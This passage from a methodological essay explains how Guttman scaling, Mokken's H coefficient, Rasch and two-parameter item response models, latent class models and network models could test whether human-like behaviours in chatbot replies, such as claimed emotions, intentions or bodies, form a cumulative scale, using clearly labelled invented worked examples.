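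The coefficient can also be misleadingly low. Linacre simulated answers from the Rasch model, in which respondents at lower levels are less likely to endorse harder items but still can. Reproducibility barely depended on the number of items or respondents, but it did depend on how widely they were spread along the scale. Reaching 0.90 required a varied group of respondents. A study of replies from a single cautious assistant might therefore miss a real but imperfect order that would be visible across many products. Linacre concluded that such coefficients "have little to offer in evaluating data quality".

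### Choices that improve the fit

Researchers can also raise the coefficient by choosing what to score. Guttman treated items as samples from a "universe of content", meaning all the statements about a single attribute. The psychologist Leon Festinger objected in 1947 that this was subjective, which Guttman disputed. Wilkins sided with Festinger, because investigators can only use their own judgement to decide whether statements concern one attribute. With chatbots, a researcher could see that disclaimers do not fit and then decide that they were never part of the attribute. The remaining items would look more like a scale, but the evidence for a general order of human-like behaviour would be no stronger.

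Merging items has a similar effect. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* tested infants' social skills and found that some tasks had pass rates too similar to put in order. It counted an infant as passing a stage if the infant passed either of two such tasks, which left a four-stage scale. Merging tasks this way is reasonable if the theory doesn't predict which comes first, but would be misleading if it does.

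Merging two items can hide the lack of a clear order between them. Of the invented replies, 20 claim an intention without an emotion and 12 do the reverse, a difference small enough to be chance. If the researcher merges the two items into "claims an intention or an emotion", the errors fall from 28 to 8 and reproducibility rises from 0.93 to 0.97, but only because the two items are no longer compared.

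Software can automate such choices. In *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (2015), He, Rubinstein and colleagues searched the forums of three online courses for discussion topics that would form a Guttman scale. Each topic was an item, and a student scored 1 for posting on it. Topics found by an ordinary topic-finding algorithm had a coefficient of reproducibility of 0.60. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from an ideal Guttman pattern based on the students' grades, the coefficient rose to nearly 1.0.

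That result shows the algorithm can find topics that fit the pattern, but it is not independent evidence that students' posting follows a natural order, because the algorithm was partly optimised for that order. He and colleagues also chose the cut-off between 0 and 1 that gave the highest coefficient, for both algorithms. A chatbot study would have a similar problem if a judge model scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and the researcher chose among several cut-offs in the same way. It would be better to fix the items and cut-offs on one set of replies and test the order on another.

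### Comparing the errors with chance

The most direct fix is to calculate how much reproducibility unrelated items would show. In *Simple Statistical Methods for Scalogram Analysis*, Goodman (1959) developed confidence intervals and tests of whether a coefficient differs from that value. In *A Statistical Test for the Significance of a Coefficient of Reproducibility*, Sagi derived the exact distribution of the coefficient for independent items. Sagi also calculated how discarding badly fitting items changes the result that chance would produce, so researchers who discard items can allow for the effect.

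Bert Green's index of consistency is 0 when reproducibility is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The study of infants' social skills used Green's guideline of at least 0.50, together with a reproducibility of at least 0.90. Applying the same idea to the invented replies, with errors counted from the totals, gives 1 − 28/53, or 0.47, so they narrowly miss the guideline despite passing both older tests. The independent behaviours score 0 on average, however common or rare they are.

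A chance comparison depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Kenny and Rubin proposed one version that assumes independent items and another that preserves both the frequency of each item and each respondent's total. The second allows for some replies containing more human-like behaviour than others. If the data fit a perfect order better than the first version predicts, that could mean only that behaviours cluster in the same replies, in no fixed order.

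Factor analysis, a common way of sorting items into dimensions by their correlations, is not a safe substitute. In *Mokken Scale Analysis*, van Schuur (2003) constructed a perfect Guttman scale of six political activities for 100 imaginary people. Between 45 and 50 people voted for each of three offices, and 2 to 10 took part in each of three party activities. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, still separated voting from party activity as if they were two dimensions.

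The split came from the difference in frequency. Common items correlate strongly with each other, as do rare items, but a common item cannot correlate strongly with a rare one even when the order is perfect. Claims to a body and to a past might therefore appear to form their own dimension only because both are rare. Wilkins found such a split in an artificial perfect scale but not in the real data sets he analysed.

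### Exceptions as structure or as noise

Researchers who find too many errors for a perfect scale can treat them as evidence of a more complicated structure and look, for example, for several scales. Wilkins describes a method by James Lingoes that starts with one item, adds the item that agrees with it most, and continues until the next addition would produce too many errors. It then starts another scale with the remaining items. For chatbots, this method could reveal one order for emotional claims and another for bodily ones, although very rare behaviours would still fit almost any scale.

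Another approach keeps all the items together but does not require them to follow a single order. *Some results of ordering theory for guttman scaling* describes such a method and reports that four or more items are very unlikely to form a Guttman scale. In the invented data, suppose that claimed intention and claimed emotion each require first-person speech but neither requires the other, and that a claimed body requires all three. The ten replies with the pattern 1010 then fit, which reduces the misfitting replies from 14 to 4. Because the researcher found this arrangement by looking at the exceptions, they would need new data to confirm it.

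The alternative is to treat exceptions as random and test whether the order holds as a tendency. Van Schuur notes that standard statistical packages dropped Guttman's procedure, partly because it measured fit poorly, while probabilistic methods developed from the same idea. *Guttman error graphs* (Reichenheim, Moraes and Bastos, 2026) uses one such method, which divides the number of Guttman errors for each pair of items by the number expected if the items were independent. The H coefficient is based on this ratio.

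## Mokken scaling: whether the order is stronger than chance

Jane Loevinger proposed the H coefficient in 1948, and Robert Mokken built a scaling method around it in 1971. In Mokken scaling, behaviours can form a scale despite some exceptions to their order, as long as there are clearly fewer exceptions than unrelated behaviours would produce.

### Calculating H

For a pair of items, the formula is:

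H = 1 − (observed Guttman errors / errors expected if the items were independent)

In the 100 invented replies used to illustrate Guttman's test, 36 claim an intention and 28 claim an emotion. If the two behaviours were unrelated, 64 per cent of the 28 replies that claim an emotion, or 17.92, would not claim an intention. The actual number is 12, so H is 1 − 12/17.92, or 0.33. H is 1 when a pair has no errors, 0 when it has as many as chance predicts, and negative when it has more.

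| Guttman error | Observed | Expected by chance | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention without "I" | 0 | 4.32 | 1.00 |
| Emotion without "I" | 2 | 3.36 | 0.40 |
| Body without "I" | 0 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Emotion without intention | 12 | 17.92 | 0.33 |
| Body without intention | 2 | 3.84 | 0.48 |
| Body without emotion | 2 | 4.32 | 0.54 |
| All pairs | 18 | 34.48 | 0.48 |

The H of a single item uses the errors in every pair that includes it. Claimed emotion has 16 errors against 25.60 expected, so its H is 0.375, the lowest of the four. Intention has an H of 0.46, body 0.55 and first-person speech 0.76. The H of the whole scale uses the errors in all six pairs and is 1 − 18/34.48, or 0.48.

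By Mokken's rules of thumb, a scale is weak if H is between 0.3 and 0.4, medium between 0.4 and 0.5, and strong from 0.5 upwards. If H is below 0.3, the items do not count as a scale. *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis* (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2017) also requires every pair of items to have an H above zero and every item to have an H that reaches a minimum the researcher chooses, usually 0.3. The invented replies meet both conditions and form a medium scale. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the item H to flag benchmark questions that may be faulty.

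H avoids the main flaw of Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility, which can be high even when behaviours are unrelated. The four unrelated behaviours that reached a reproducibility of about 0.97 produce about nine Guttman errors in every 100 replies. This is about the number expected by chance, so H is zero on average.

H also differs across the four cases in which claimed emotions and claimed pasts had identical percentages. It is 1 for the cumulative order, 0.67 for the human persona with exceptions, 0 for no relation and −0.67 for mutual exclusion.

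A difference in frequency between two items lowers their ordinary correlation but not their H. All six invented replies that claim a body also use "I", but the correlation between the two behaviours is only 0.09, because using "I" is very common and claiming a body is very rare. H is the covariance of two items divided by the largest covariance their frequencies allow, so this pair has an H of 1. H therefore avoids the problem that led principal component analysis to split van Schuur's perfect scale in two.

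But a perfect H for a rare behaviour can be based on only a few replies. Even if claiming a body were unrelated to using "I", there would be a 45 per cent chance that all six replies claiming a body contained the pronoun. The H of the whole scale is also uncertain. If the 100 replies were a random sample, its standard error would be about 0.12, giving a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.25 ("not a scale") to 0.71 ("strong").

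The medium result also depends partly on the grammatical link between "I" and the other claims. Leaving first-person speech out of the invented data reduces H from 0.48 to 0.39, so the three remaining behaviours form only a weak scale. A study of chatbot behaviours should therefore report H both with and without first-person speech.

### When a total score can rank replies

Mokken's first model, *monotone homogeneity*, sets out when a higher total indicates a higher level of the latent variable. It has three assumptions:

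- **Unidimensionality.** One latent variable explains why the behaviours occur together.
- **Local independence.** Among replies at the same level of that variable, the behaviours are unrelated.
- **Monotonicity.** As the level rises, each behaviour becomes more likely or stays equally likely, but never becomes less likely.

If all three assumptions hold for yes-or-no items, replies with higher totals will on average be higher on the latent variable. The rising curves need not have any particular shape. The model justifies only ranking the replies, not giving them numerical values on the latent variable.

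A positive H is necessary for this model but does not establish it. Sijtsma and van der Ark point out that low positive values are compatible with several dimensions, local dependence or item response curves that decrease. Researchers therefore have to check the model's assumptions separately.

A monotonicity check compares each item with the *rest score*, the total on all the other items. Among the invented replies, the share that claim an emotion is 2 of 12 (17 per cent) when none of the other three behaviours is present, 10 of 50 (20 per cent) when one is, 12 of 34 (35 per cent) when two are, and 4 of 4 when all three are. The share rises at each step, as the model requires. Babel and colleagues' framework implies that disclaimers disappear above Level 1, in which case they would probably fail this check.

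Local independence is especially hard to satisfy in text because one phrase can count as two behaviours. "I love the feel of rain on my skin" claims both an emotion and a body. If a model often produces such sentences, the two items will occur together even among replies that are equally human-like overall, and H will be higher because the coder counted one sentence as two behaviours. One check is to group replies by their scores on the remaining items and see whether the pair is still related within the groups. *Using Scalability Coefficients and Conditional Association to Assess Monotone Homogeneity* (Straat, 2012) presents a systematic version of this check.

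Sijtsma and van der Ark applied Straat's method to a 14-item personality questionnaire that 541 heart patients had completed. It flagged the only two items with reversed scoring, "I make contact easily when I meet people" and "I often talk to strangers". The two items were related beyond what the latent variable explained, and the researchers suggested revising them. A reversed item such as "contains no disclaimer" could cause a similar problem in a chatbot study.

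Like reproducibility, H depends on how much the respondents differ. If every reply came from the same level of the latent variable, local independence would make the behaviours unrelated and H would be zero, even if the model were correct. Straat found that the items on an anxiety and depression questionnaire had higher coefficients among heart patients than in a non-clinical sample. Three items about restlessness met the usual minimum of 0.3 only among the patients. A value of H therefore describes a set of behaviours in a particular sample and may not hold for other products.

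### When the order of behaviours is stable

Monotone homogeneity can rank replies without putting the behaviours in a fixed order. Mokken's second model, *double monotonicity*, also assumes that the items' curves do not cross. For yes-or-no items, this gives an invariant item ordering, which is necessary for a total score to indicate which behaviours a reply probably contains.

The curves can cross even when H is high. The table below gives two invented sets of 200 conversations. In each set, half the conversations are mildly human-like and half strongly so, and the two behaviours are independent within each half.

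| | Stable order | Changing order |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, in 100 mild conversations | 25 | 30 |
| Past, in 100 mild conversations | 8 | 0 |
| Emotion, in 100 strong conversations | 75 | 70 |
| Past, in 100 strong conversations | 72 | 80 |
| Past without emotion, in all 200 | 24 | 24 |
| Expected by chance | 40 | 40 |
| H | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In both sets, 100 conversations contain a claim to an emotion, 80 contain a claim to a past, and H is 0.40. But in the set with the changing order, a claimed past is rarer than a claimed emotion in mild conversations and more common in strong ones. Someone who knew only the percentages and H could not tell the two sets apart. Sijtsma, Meijer and van der Ark (2011) make the same point in *Mokken scale analysis as time goes by* with two pairs of smooth curves, one pair that crosses and one that doesn't, both of which also give an H of 0.40. They wrote the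 article partly because other researchers had treated a high H as evidence of an ordered scale.

H counts exceptions across the whole sample, and curves that cross can produce the same number of exceptions as curves that do not. A fairly high H therefore does not show that the order is fairly stable. The two are easy to confuse because a perfect Guttman scale has both an H of 1 and an invariant ordering.

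Sijtsma and colleagues describe a direct check that Rudy Ligtvoet and colleagues published in 2010. For each pair of items, researchers group the respondents by their total on all the other items. They look for reversals, which are groups where the item that is rarer overall is the more common of the two. They ignore very small reversals and test whether the rest are larger than chance would explain.

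In the invented replies, the pair to worry about is intention and emotion, which are close in frequency. The groups come from the other two behaviours, first-person speech and a claimed body:

| Other behaviours present | Replies | Claim an intention | Claim an emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| One | 82 | 32 | 22 |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The order reverses in the first group, but two replies are too few to count as a significant violation. The check finds no significant violation mainly because there is hardly any data at either end of the scale, where a crossing would matter most.

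Researchers can also calculate the coefficient HT, which measures how far respondents agree on the order of the items. It has the same form as H, with respondents and items exchanged. Ligtvoet and colleagues suggested a minimum of 0.3. HT is meaningful only after the ordering check, and it is higher when the items' curves are further apart.

The invented replies have an HT of 0.81, well above the minimum, but this falls to 0.41 without first-person speech. Half of the apparent agreement therefore comes from the least interesting part of the order, the large gap between first-person pronouns, which appear in 88 per cent of replies, and the other behaviours, which each appear in 36 per cent or fewer.

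In real questionnaires, the order is often the weak point. Sijtsma and colleagues analysed six short scales on which 268 boys had rated themselves in areas such as schoolwork and friendships. They found no significant violation of the ordering in five of the six, but every HT was 0.15 or lower. On the physical appearance scale, H was 0.38 but HT was only 0.01, because the items were so similar in difficulty that they had almost no order.

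The heart patients' questionnaire gave a similar result. It has seven items on the tendency to feel negative emotions and seven on the tendency to be inhibited with other people. The H values were high, at 0.55 and 0.52, but only 4 of the 14 items showed no sign of a violation in the strictest test of the ordering. The questionnaire can rank patients well on each trait, but a patient's total gives little indication of which statements they agreed with.

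Sijtsma and van der Ark examined 91 articles from 2015 and early 2016 that used Mokken scaling. Of these, 97 per cent reported H coefficients, but only 32 per cent reported on monotonicity and 22 per cent on invariant ordering. A chatbot study that reported only H would have tested whether the behaviours occur together more than chance predicts, but not whether they form a cumulative scale.

Researchers sometimes grade behaviours instead of marking them present or absent, as Maczan did by rating self-reference from 0 to 2. For graded items, the original version of double monotonicity requires that the curves for each *step* do not cross. Sijtsma and colleagues show that the average ratings of two items can change order even when this requirement is met. Researchers who grade behaviours should therefore test the order of the whole items directly.

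### Automated item selection and its weaknesses

Mokken scaling became popular largely because software can sort a set of items into scales. The usual procedure resembles the one by Lingoes, but it uses H instead of counting errors. It works as follows:

1. Choose a minimum item H, usually 0.3.
2. Start with the pair of items that has the highest significant H.
3. Add the item that gives the highest H for the whole group, provided that it is positively related to every item already chosen and reaches the minimum.
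4. Repeat until no remaining item qualifies, then start a second scale with the items that are left.

The number of scales the procedure finds is an unreliable guide to the number of dimensions, so it cannot settle whether human-like behaviours form one scale or several.

*A comparative study of test dimensionality assessment procedures under nonparametric IRT models* (van Abswoude, van der Ark and Sijtsma, 2004) tested the procedure on simulated yes-or-no answers from 2,000 respondents. In one condition, seven items were strongly related to one trait and seven to another. With the minimum set at 0.3, the procedure separated the two traits when the correlation between them was 0 or 0.2, but put all 14 items into one scale when the correlation was 0.4. Another method, DETECT, which examines how items vary together among respondents with similar totals, separated the traits even at a correlation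 of 0.8.

The procedure also made the opposite mistake, splitting up items that measured a single trait. When 14 such items were only weakly related to the trait, the software put ten in one scale and two in another, and left two out. DETECT often made this mistake too.

Emotional claims and claims to autonomy may be separate dimensions, as the taxonomies of DeVrio and Karami suggest. If companion apps tend to produce more of both, the two dimensions would be correlated, and automated selection could easily merge them into one scale with a respectable H. The number of scales found at the usual minimum H would therefore not settle whether the taxonomies are right.

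A partial remedy is to repeat the selection with different minimum values. Sijtsma and van der Ark recommend 12 runs, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.55 in steps of 0.05. As the minimum rises, the first scale should gradually lose items if there is one dimension, or break into separate scales of a reasonable size if there are several.

With the heart patients' questionnaire, the software put 13 of the 14 items into a single scale at every minimum up to 0.30. At 0.40, the items separated into the two traits the questionnaire was designed to measure. Someone who ran the procedure only once, at the usual setting, would have missed this split. Sijtsma and van der Ark warn that real data may not follow either pattern clearly, so the decision still takes judgement.

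Straat notes that in the step-by-step search, an item can qualify when it joins a scale and then fall below the minimum as later items are added. The search also never goes back to consider other combinations, so it may miss the best one. Van Abswoude, Vermunt and colleagues similarly object in *Mokken Scale Analysis Using Hierarchical Clustering Procedures* that it may not find the main dimensions in the data. Straat's alternative is a genetic algorithm, which generates many ways of dividing up the items and repeatedly recombines the best ones. It searches more thoroughly but still aims for the longest possible scale. In Straat's simulations with strong items and two traits correlated at 0.6, the genetic algorithm merged the traits into one scale even in very large samples, whereas the step-by-step search usually kept them apart.

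Researchers who already have a theory can skip the selection and calculate H for the groups of items that the theory predicts. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) did this in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, using a survey of 386 people about their reliance on language models. They analysed six items on relying on a model for tasks and six on treating it as a companion. The item coefficients ranged from 0.42 to 0.64, well above the minimum. They were calculated separately for each group, so they support each subscale but do not show whether all 12 items would form a single scale.

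A researcher could compare the two views of human-like behaviours by calculating H within each proposed category and then across all of them. If emotional claims and claims to autonomy each formed a strong scale, but many pairs across the two categories had an H near zero, a single total score would be hard to defend. A high H across the categories would give some support to a single scale, but the researcher would still need to test dimensionality separately and check the ordering.

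### How many replies are needed

Straat simulated questionnaires of 10 or 20 items, each with five answer options, to find out how many respondents automated selection needs. The minimum item H was set at 0.3. To sort at least 95 per cent of the items correctly, the procedure needed 250 to 500 respondents when the items' true H was about 0.42, and 1,250 to 2,000 when it was about 0.32 or 0.22.

The distance between an item's true H and the minimum matters most. An item with a true H just above the minimum of 0.3 will fall below it in many samples, so the software will include the item in one study and reject it in the next. Claimed emotion, at 0.375 in the invented data, could easily be such an item. Straat's figures are only a rough guide for chatbot research, since yes-or-no items carry less information than five-point ratings and some of the behaviours are very rare.

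Estimating H precisely also takes a large sample. For the invented scale, reducing the standard error from 0.12 to 0.03 would take about 1,600 replies. The confidence interval would then run from roughly 0.42 to 0.54, which still includes both "medium" and "strong" values.

These figures assume that the respondents are independent. Twenty answers to the same prompt are less independent than answers to twenty different prompts, because they share a topic and often much of their wording. The number of respondents also depends on what counts as one. It is easy to collect 1,600 replies, but if a researcher wants to know whether *models* form a scale, 1,600 replies from one chatbot count as a single respondent, so the study needs many different models.

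## Rasch and other item response models

Item response models give a formula for how likely a behaviour is at a given level of the latent variable. Mokken scaling can rank replies but has no such formula. With the formula, a researcher can calculate how often the order of behaviours should fail by chance and check whether it fails more often than that.

Most of these models come from educational testing, where the latent variable is ability and a score of 1 is a correct answer.

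### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960. The probability that an item is present depends only on the gap between the respondent's level, θ, and the item's difficulty, b:

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

When the level equals the difficulty, the probability is 0.5. Suppose that first-person speech has a difficulty of −2, claimed intention 0.5 and claimed emotion 1. The formula then gives these probabilities:

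| Level of the reply | Uses "I" | Claims an intention | Claims an emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

A Rasch scale is cumulative in its probabilities, which put the behaviours in the same order in every row, but any single reply may depart from that order. At level 0, the chance of an emotion without an intention is 0.27 × 0.62, or about 17 per cent. Across all three behaviours, 21 per cent of replies at this level should contain at least one Guttman error. Errors become rarer as the curves get steeper, and Guttman's perfect scale is the extreme case. If all three curves were five times as steep, fewer than 1 per cent of replies at level 0 would contain an error.

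The gap in difficulty between two items is easy to estimate, because only replies with exactly one of the two behaviours matter. In the 100 invented replies used for Guttman's test, 20 claim an intention without an emotion and 12 claim an emotion without an intention. Under the Rasch model, the natural logarithm of 20/12, about 0.51, estimates the gap. The levels of the replies cancel out of this calculation, so if the model is right, samples of cautious assistants and chatty companions should give the same gap, apart from sampling error.

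### What equal discrimination buys

The Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination, so all the item response curves have the same slope and never cross. The model therefore satisfies double monotonicity, and the order of the behaviours is the same at every level of the trait.

Equal discrimination also means that once a researcher knows a reply's total, knowing which behaviours are present adds nothing to the estimate of its level. Among replies with two of the three behaviours in the table, the model predicts that 60 per cent will have "I" and an intention, 37 per cent "I" and an emotion, and 3 per cent an intention and an emotion. These percentages are the same whether the replies come from level −2 or level 2.

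This is a strict assumption, and researchers disagree about what to do when it fails. Followers of Rasch treat the model as a standard for measurement, so they look for faults in items that do not fit. Others add parameters until the model describes the data.

### Infit and outfit

Two statistics, infit and outfit, compare the variation in an item's scores with the variation that the Rasch model predicts. Both use the residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted probability, P. Outfit is the average of the squared residuals after each is divided by its predicted variance, P(1 − P). Infit is the sum of the squared residuals divided by the sum of the predicted variances, so it gives more weight to replies whose level is close to the item's difficulty.

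Both statistics should be about 1. As *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) explains, a value of 1.2 means 20 per cent more variation than the model predicts, and 0.8 means 20 per cent less.

Outfit is much more sensitive than infit to isolated unexpected replies. A reply at level −2 has only a 5 per cent chance of claiming an emotion, so if it does claim one, its squared residual is about 20 times the predicted variance. If 99 other replies are at level 0 and vary exactly as predicted, this one reply raises outfit from 1 to 1.19, but infit only to 1.04. A high outfit for a rare claim, such as having a body or a childhood, may therefore come from a handful of replies, which a researcher can read.

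A high infit is usually more serious than a low one, because it suggests the behaviour is only loosely related to the latent variable. A low infit can also indicate a problem. For example, if a coder infers an intention from every claimed emotion, the scores will follow the order more closely than the model predicts.

There is no agreed cut-off for infit. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) gives 0.5 to 1.5 as generally acceptable. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) uses an upper limit of 1.3 and a stricter one of 1.1 recommended for samples above 1,000. An item with an infit of 1.2 could pass or fail depending on which limit the researcher chose, so a chatbot study should fix its limits in advance.

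### One dimension without one order

The two-parameter model gives each item its own discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose claimed intention has a discrimination of 0.8 and a difficulty of 0.5, while claimed emotion has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1. Emotion is the harder item, but its probability rises much more sharply as the underlying trait increases.

| Level of the reply | Claims an intention | Claims an emotion |
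|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The curves cross where 0.8(θ − 0.5) equals 2(θ − 1), at a level of about 1.33. Intention is the more common behaviour below that level, and emotion above it. At level 2, an emotion without an intention is more than twice as likely as an intention without an emotion (20 per cent against 9 per cent).

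The behaviours in this example have no fixed order, even though a single latent variable explains them all. Someone who studied office assistants at level 0 would correctly report that intention comes first in their sample, and someone who studied companion apps at level 2 would correctly report the opposite in theirs.

In this model, replies with the same total can also have different estimated levels. A reply that claims only an emotion gives stronger evidence of a high level than one that claims only an intention, although both have a total of one, because the best estimate of the level weights each behaviour by its discrimination.

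In the two-parameter model, the curves of any two items with different discriminations cross, but the crossing may not matter in practice. If claimed emotion had a difficulty of 3 instead of 1, the curves would cross at about 4.7, which might be far above the level of any real reply. The order of two items is most secure when their difficulties are far apart and their discriminations are similar.

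Researchers can compare the two models to check whether items need separate discriminations. *GLAT* (2024), which presents a 25-question test of knowledge about generative AI, does this with two indices that reward fit and penalise extra parameters, where lower values are better. The two-parameter model did better on the Akaike criterion (7,806 against 7,824), but the Rasch model did better on the Bayesian criterion (7,904 against 7,960), which penalises parameters more heavily. When results are this mixed, it would be unwise to base a claim about a fixed order on the choice of model. Checking directly for reversals, as in Mokken scaling, is more informative.

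### Testing for more than one dimension

The simplest test for further dimensions is to correlate the residuals of each pair of items. A high correlation means two behaviours share something beyond the latent variable.

Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, found such pairs in a seven-adjective measure of extraversion. People's ratings of themselves as "assertive" and "bold" were more strongly correlated than their general extraversion explained. Allowing for this and a few similar links raised the comparative fit index from 0.85 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. The links made sense as narrower parts of extraversion, but the researchers added them after seeing the data. Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*, call this kind of repair "an uncontrolled and ad-hoc process".

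When there are few items, these correlations should also average below zero even if the model is correct, so zero is the wrong baseline. Standard Rasch estimation can set each reply's level so that its predicted total equals its actual total, which makes the residuals in each reply add up to zero. If one behaviour is more frequent than predicted, others have to be less frequent than predicted. The expected average correlation is about −0.33 with four items, but only about −0.05 with 20.

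Principal component analysis can find larger groups of related residuals. If claims of sadness, affection and loneliness had high residuals in the same replies, and claims of plans, preferences and refusals had low residuals in those replies, the first component would separate emotion from autonomy. Some components will appear by chance, so researchers need to compare the largest one with the largest ones from data simulated with a single dimension.

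A more direct approach is to fit competing models:

- In a *one-factor* model, all the behaviours depend on one latent variable.
- In a *correlated-factor* model, each category has its own variable. Emotional claims might depend on one and claims to autonomy on another, and the two may be correlated.
- In a *bifactor* model, every behaviour depends on a general variable and also on one specific to its category.

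The levels view and the separate-dimensions view could both be partly right, and the bifactor model allows for this. Chatbots might differ in how human-like they are overall and also in whether they lean towards emotion or autonomy. But this model is more flexible than the other two, so a slightly better fit is weak evidence for it. The share of the common variance explained by the general variable is more useful, because a total score is easier to defend when that share is large.

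Tests of unidimensionality can disagree. *Cognitive impairments predict the behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* analyses 11 kinds of symptom in 120 patients. Three standard methods for choosing the number of factors all indicated one. However, that factor explained only 72 per cent of the common variance, and other indices also suggested that the symptoms were not essentially unidimensional. The researchers therefore tested two-factor and bifactor models as well. A chatbot study with similar results would overstate the case for a single scale if it reported only the first three methods.

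### When an item works differently for different groups

*Differential item functioning* occurs when an item is easier for one group than for another at the same level of the latent variable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, give the example of a reading question on a topic more familiar to one sex than the other. Boys and girls with equal reading ability then have unequal chances of answering it correctly.

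Claimed emotion might be easier for companion apps than for office assistants. Suppose its difficulty is 0 for companions and 1 for assistants, while claimed intention has a difficulty of 0.5 for both. At level 0, a companion claims an emotion with probability 0.50 and an intention with probability 0.38. An assistant at the same level claims an emotion with probability 0.27 and an intention with probability 0.38. The behaviours would form a Rasch scale within each product type, but their order would be opposite in the two types.

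Companion apps could also be more human-like in general, which would not count as differential functioning. To separate the two explanations, a researcher compares replies with the same total from the two groups, or adds a term to the item's formula that shifts its difficulty for one group. Chen and colleagues describe a model with such a term and point out that if every behaviour were easier for companions by the same amount, the data would look exactly as if companions were more human-like in general. The researcher therefore has to assume that at least some behaviours work the same way in both groups.

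One company's policy against claiming feelings could produce the same effect, as could differences between languages in the use of pronouns.

Researchers sometimes don't know what the groups are, because two replies from the same product may come from different hidden instructions or personas. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) presents a method for detecting differential functioning between groups that the researcher has not labelled.

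### Latent classes: kinds of reply instead of levels

On a scale, replies differ by degree. A latent class model instead divides replies into distinct kinds and treats the behaviours as statistically independent within each kind. A mixture of kinds can produce data that look like a scale.

| Invented class | Share of replies | Claim an intention | Claim an emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tool | 60% | 5% | 5% |
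| Companion | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Agent | 20% | 90% | 40% |
| All replies | 100% | 31% | 29% |

Across all the replies, the H coefficient for the two behaviours is 0.37, above Mokken's minimum of 0.3, because both behaviours are rare in plain tools and fairly common elsewhere. But companions and agents have different profiles, so neither ranks above the other. The small overall difference between intention and emotion would reverse if companions became more popular.

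Arias and colleagues demonstrated the problem by asking 548 people how well seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. A one-factor model fitted almost perfectly, with a comparative fit index of 0.99, as if the words measured a real trait. Yet a model with three classes fitted far better, with a Bayesian criterion of 7,701 against 8,749 (lower is better). The apparent trait was a mixture of three ways of filling in the form. About half the participants spread their answers in a way that looked random, 41 per cent mostly chose "very inaccurate", and 8 per cent stayed near the middle of the answer scale.

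The same comparison gave the opposite result for the real extraversion adjectives, where a continuous variable fitted better than any number of classes. When the researchers imposed three classes on those data anyway, the classes corresponded to high, moderate and low extraversion. This suggests checking whether classes of chatbots can be ordered in the same way. If each class is at least as high as the last on every behaviour, the classes are compatible with a scale that has a few broad levels. If their profiles cross, as those of the companion and the agent do, a single total will hide how they differ.

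A data set can also have both classes and levels. *Mixture of Latent Trait Analyzers for Model-Based Clustering of Categorical Data* (2013) allows a continuous variable within each class, and reports two data sets for which neither classes nor a continuous variable was sufficient alone. In chatbot data, companions and agents might each have their own scale.

### Networks: behaviours that trigger one another

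Behaviours could also occur together because one leads to another, without any latent variable behind them. This is plausible for language models, which generate each word from the text so far. For example, a model that has written "I felt sad" could naturally go on to describe what happened last spring.

*Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) describes such systems with the Ising model, which physicists use to explain magnetism. Each item has its own tendency to be present or absent, and connected items tend to match. In one example with three items, the second is connected to the first and the third, and each item has a slight tendency to be absent. The two most likely patterns are still "all absent" (35 per cent) and "all present" (19 per cent). Someone who saw only these data might conclude that the items had a common cause.

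Some network models and some item response models make identical predictions, so fit statistics cannot distinguish between them. Kistermann and colleagues explain that a network whose connections all have the same strength is equivalent to a version of the Rasch model. Kruis and Maris (2016) likewise show in *Three representations of the Ising model* that three different causal explanations can lead to equivalent mathematics. A good fit to the Rasch model therefore supports using a total score, but it is not evidence that a hidden "human-likeness" causes the behaviours.

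Ordinary data can still identify some networks. Suppose that claiming emotions leads to claiming a past, which leads to claiming a body, with no other connections. Among replies that claim a past, claims of emotion and claims of a body would then be unrelated. If a latent variable caused all three behaviours, those two claims would still be related in that group, because claiming a past is an imperfect guide to the variable's level.

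When every behaviour is connected to every other, Epskamp and colleagues suggest using experiments or closely spaced measurements over time to distinguish a network from a latent variable. An experimenter could insert a sentence in which the model claims an emotion, then count how often it goes on to claim a past. Claims of a past should become more common if the two behaviours are linked in a network, but not if a latent variable explains the whole association. However, the inserted sentence may also change the model's persona and so raise the latent variable itself. An increase in only one or two closely related behaviours would therefore be better evidence of a network than an increase in all of them.

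If the behaviours form a network, training a model to stop claiming emotions would also reduce its claims to have a past. If they instead reflect a latent variable, the same training might remove only the claims about emotions.

A procedure can also create an order by making each step depend on the one before. *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (Tutz, 2019) discusses a test question that asks for the square root of 9.0/0.3 − 5. Pupils must divide, then subtract, then take the root. The last step may be easier than the one before, but pupils can't reach it without completing the earlier ones, so the scores always form a cumulative pattern. An interviewer who asked a chatbot about its childhood only after it had claimed a feeling would produce the same pattern. Asking every question in every conversation avoids this.

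### Unfolding: behaviours that rise and then fall

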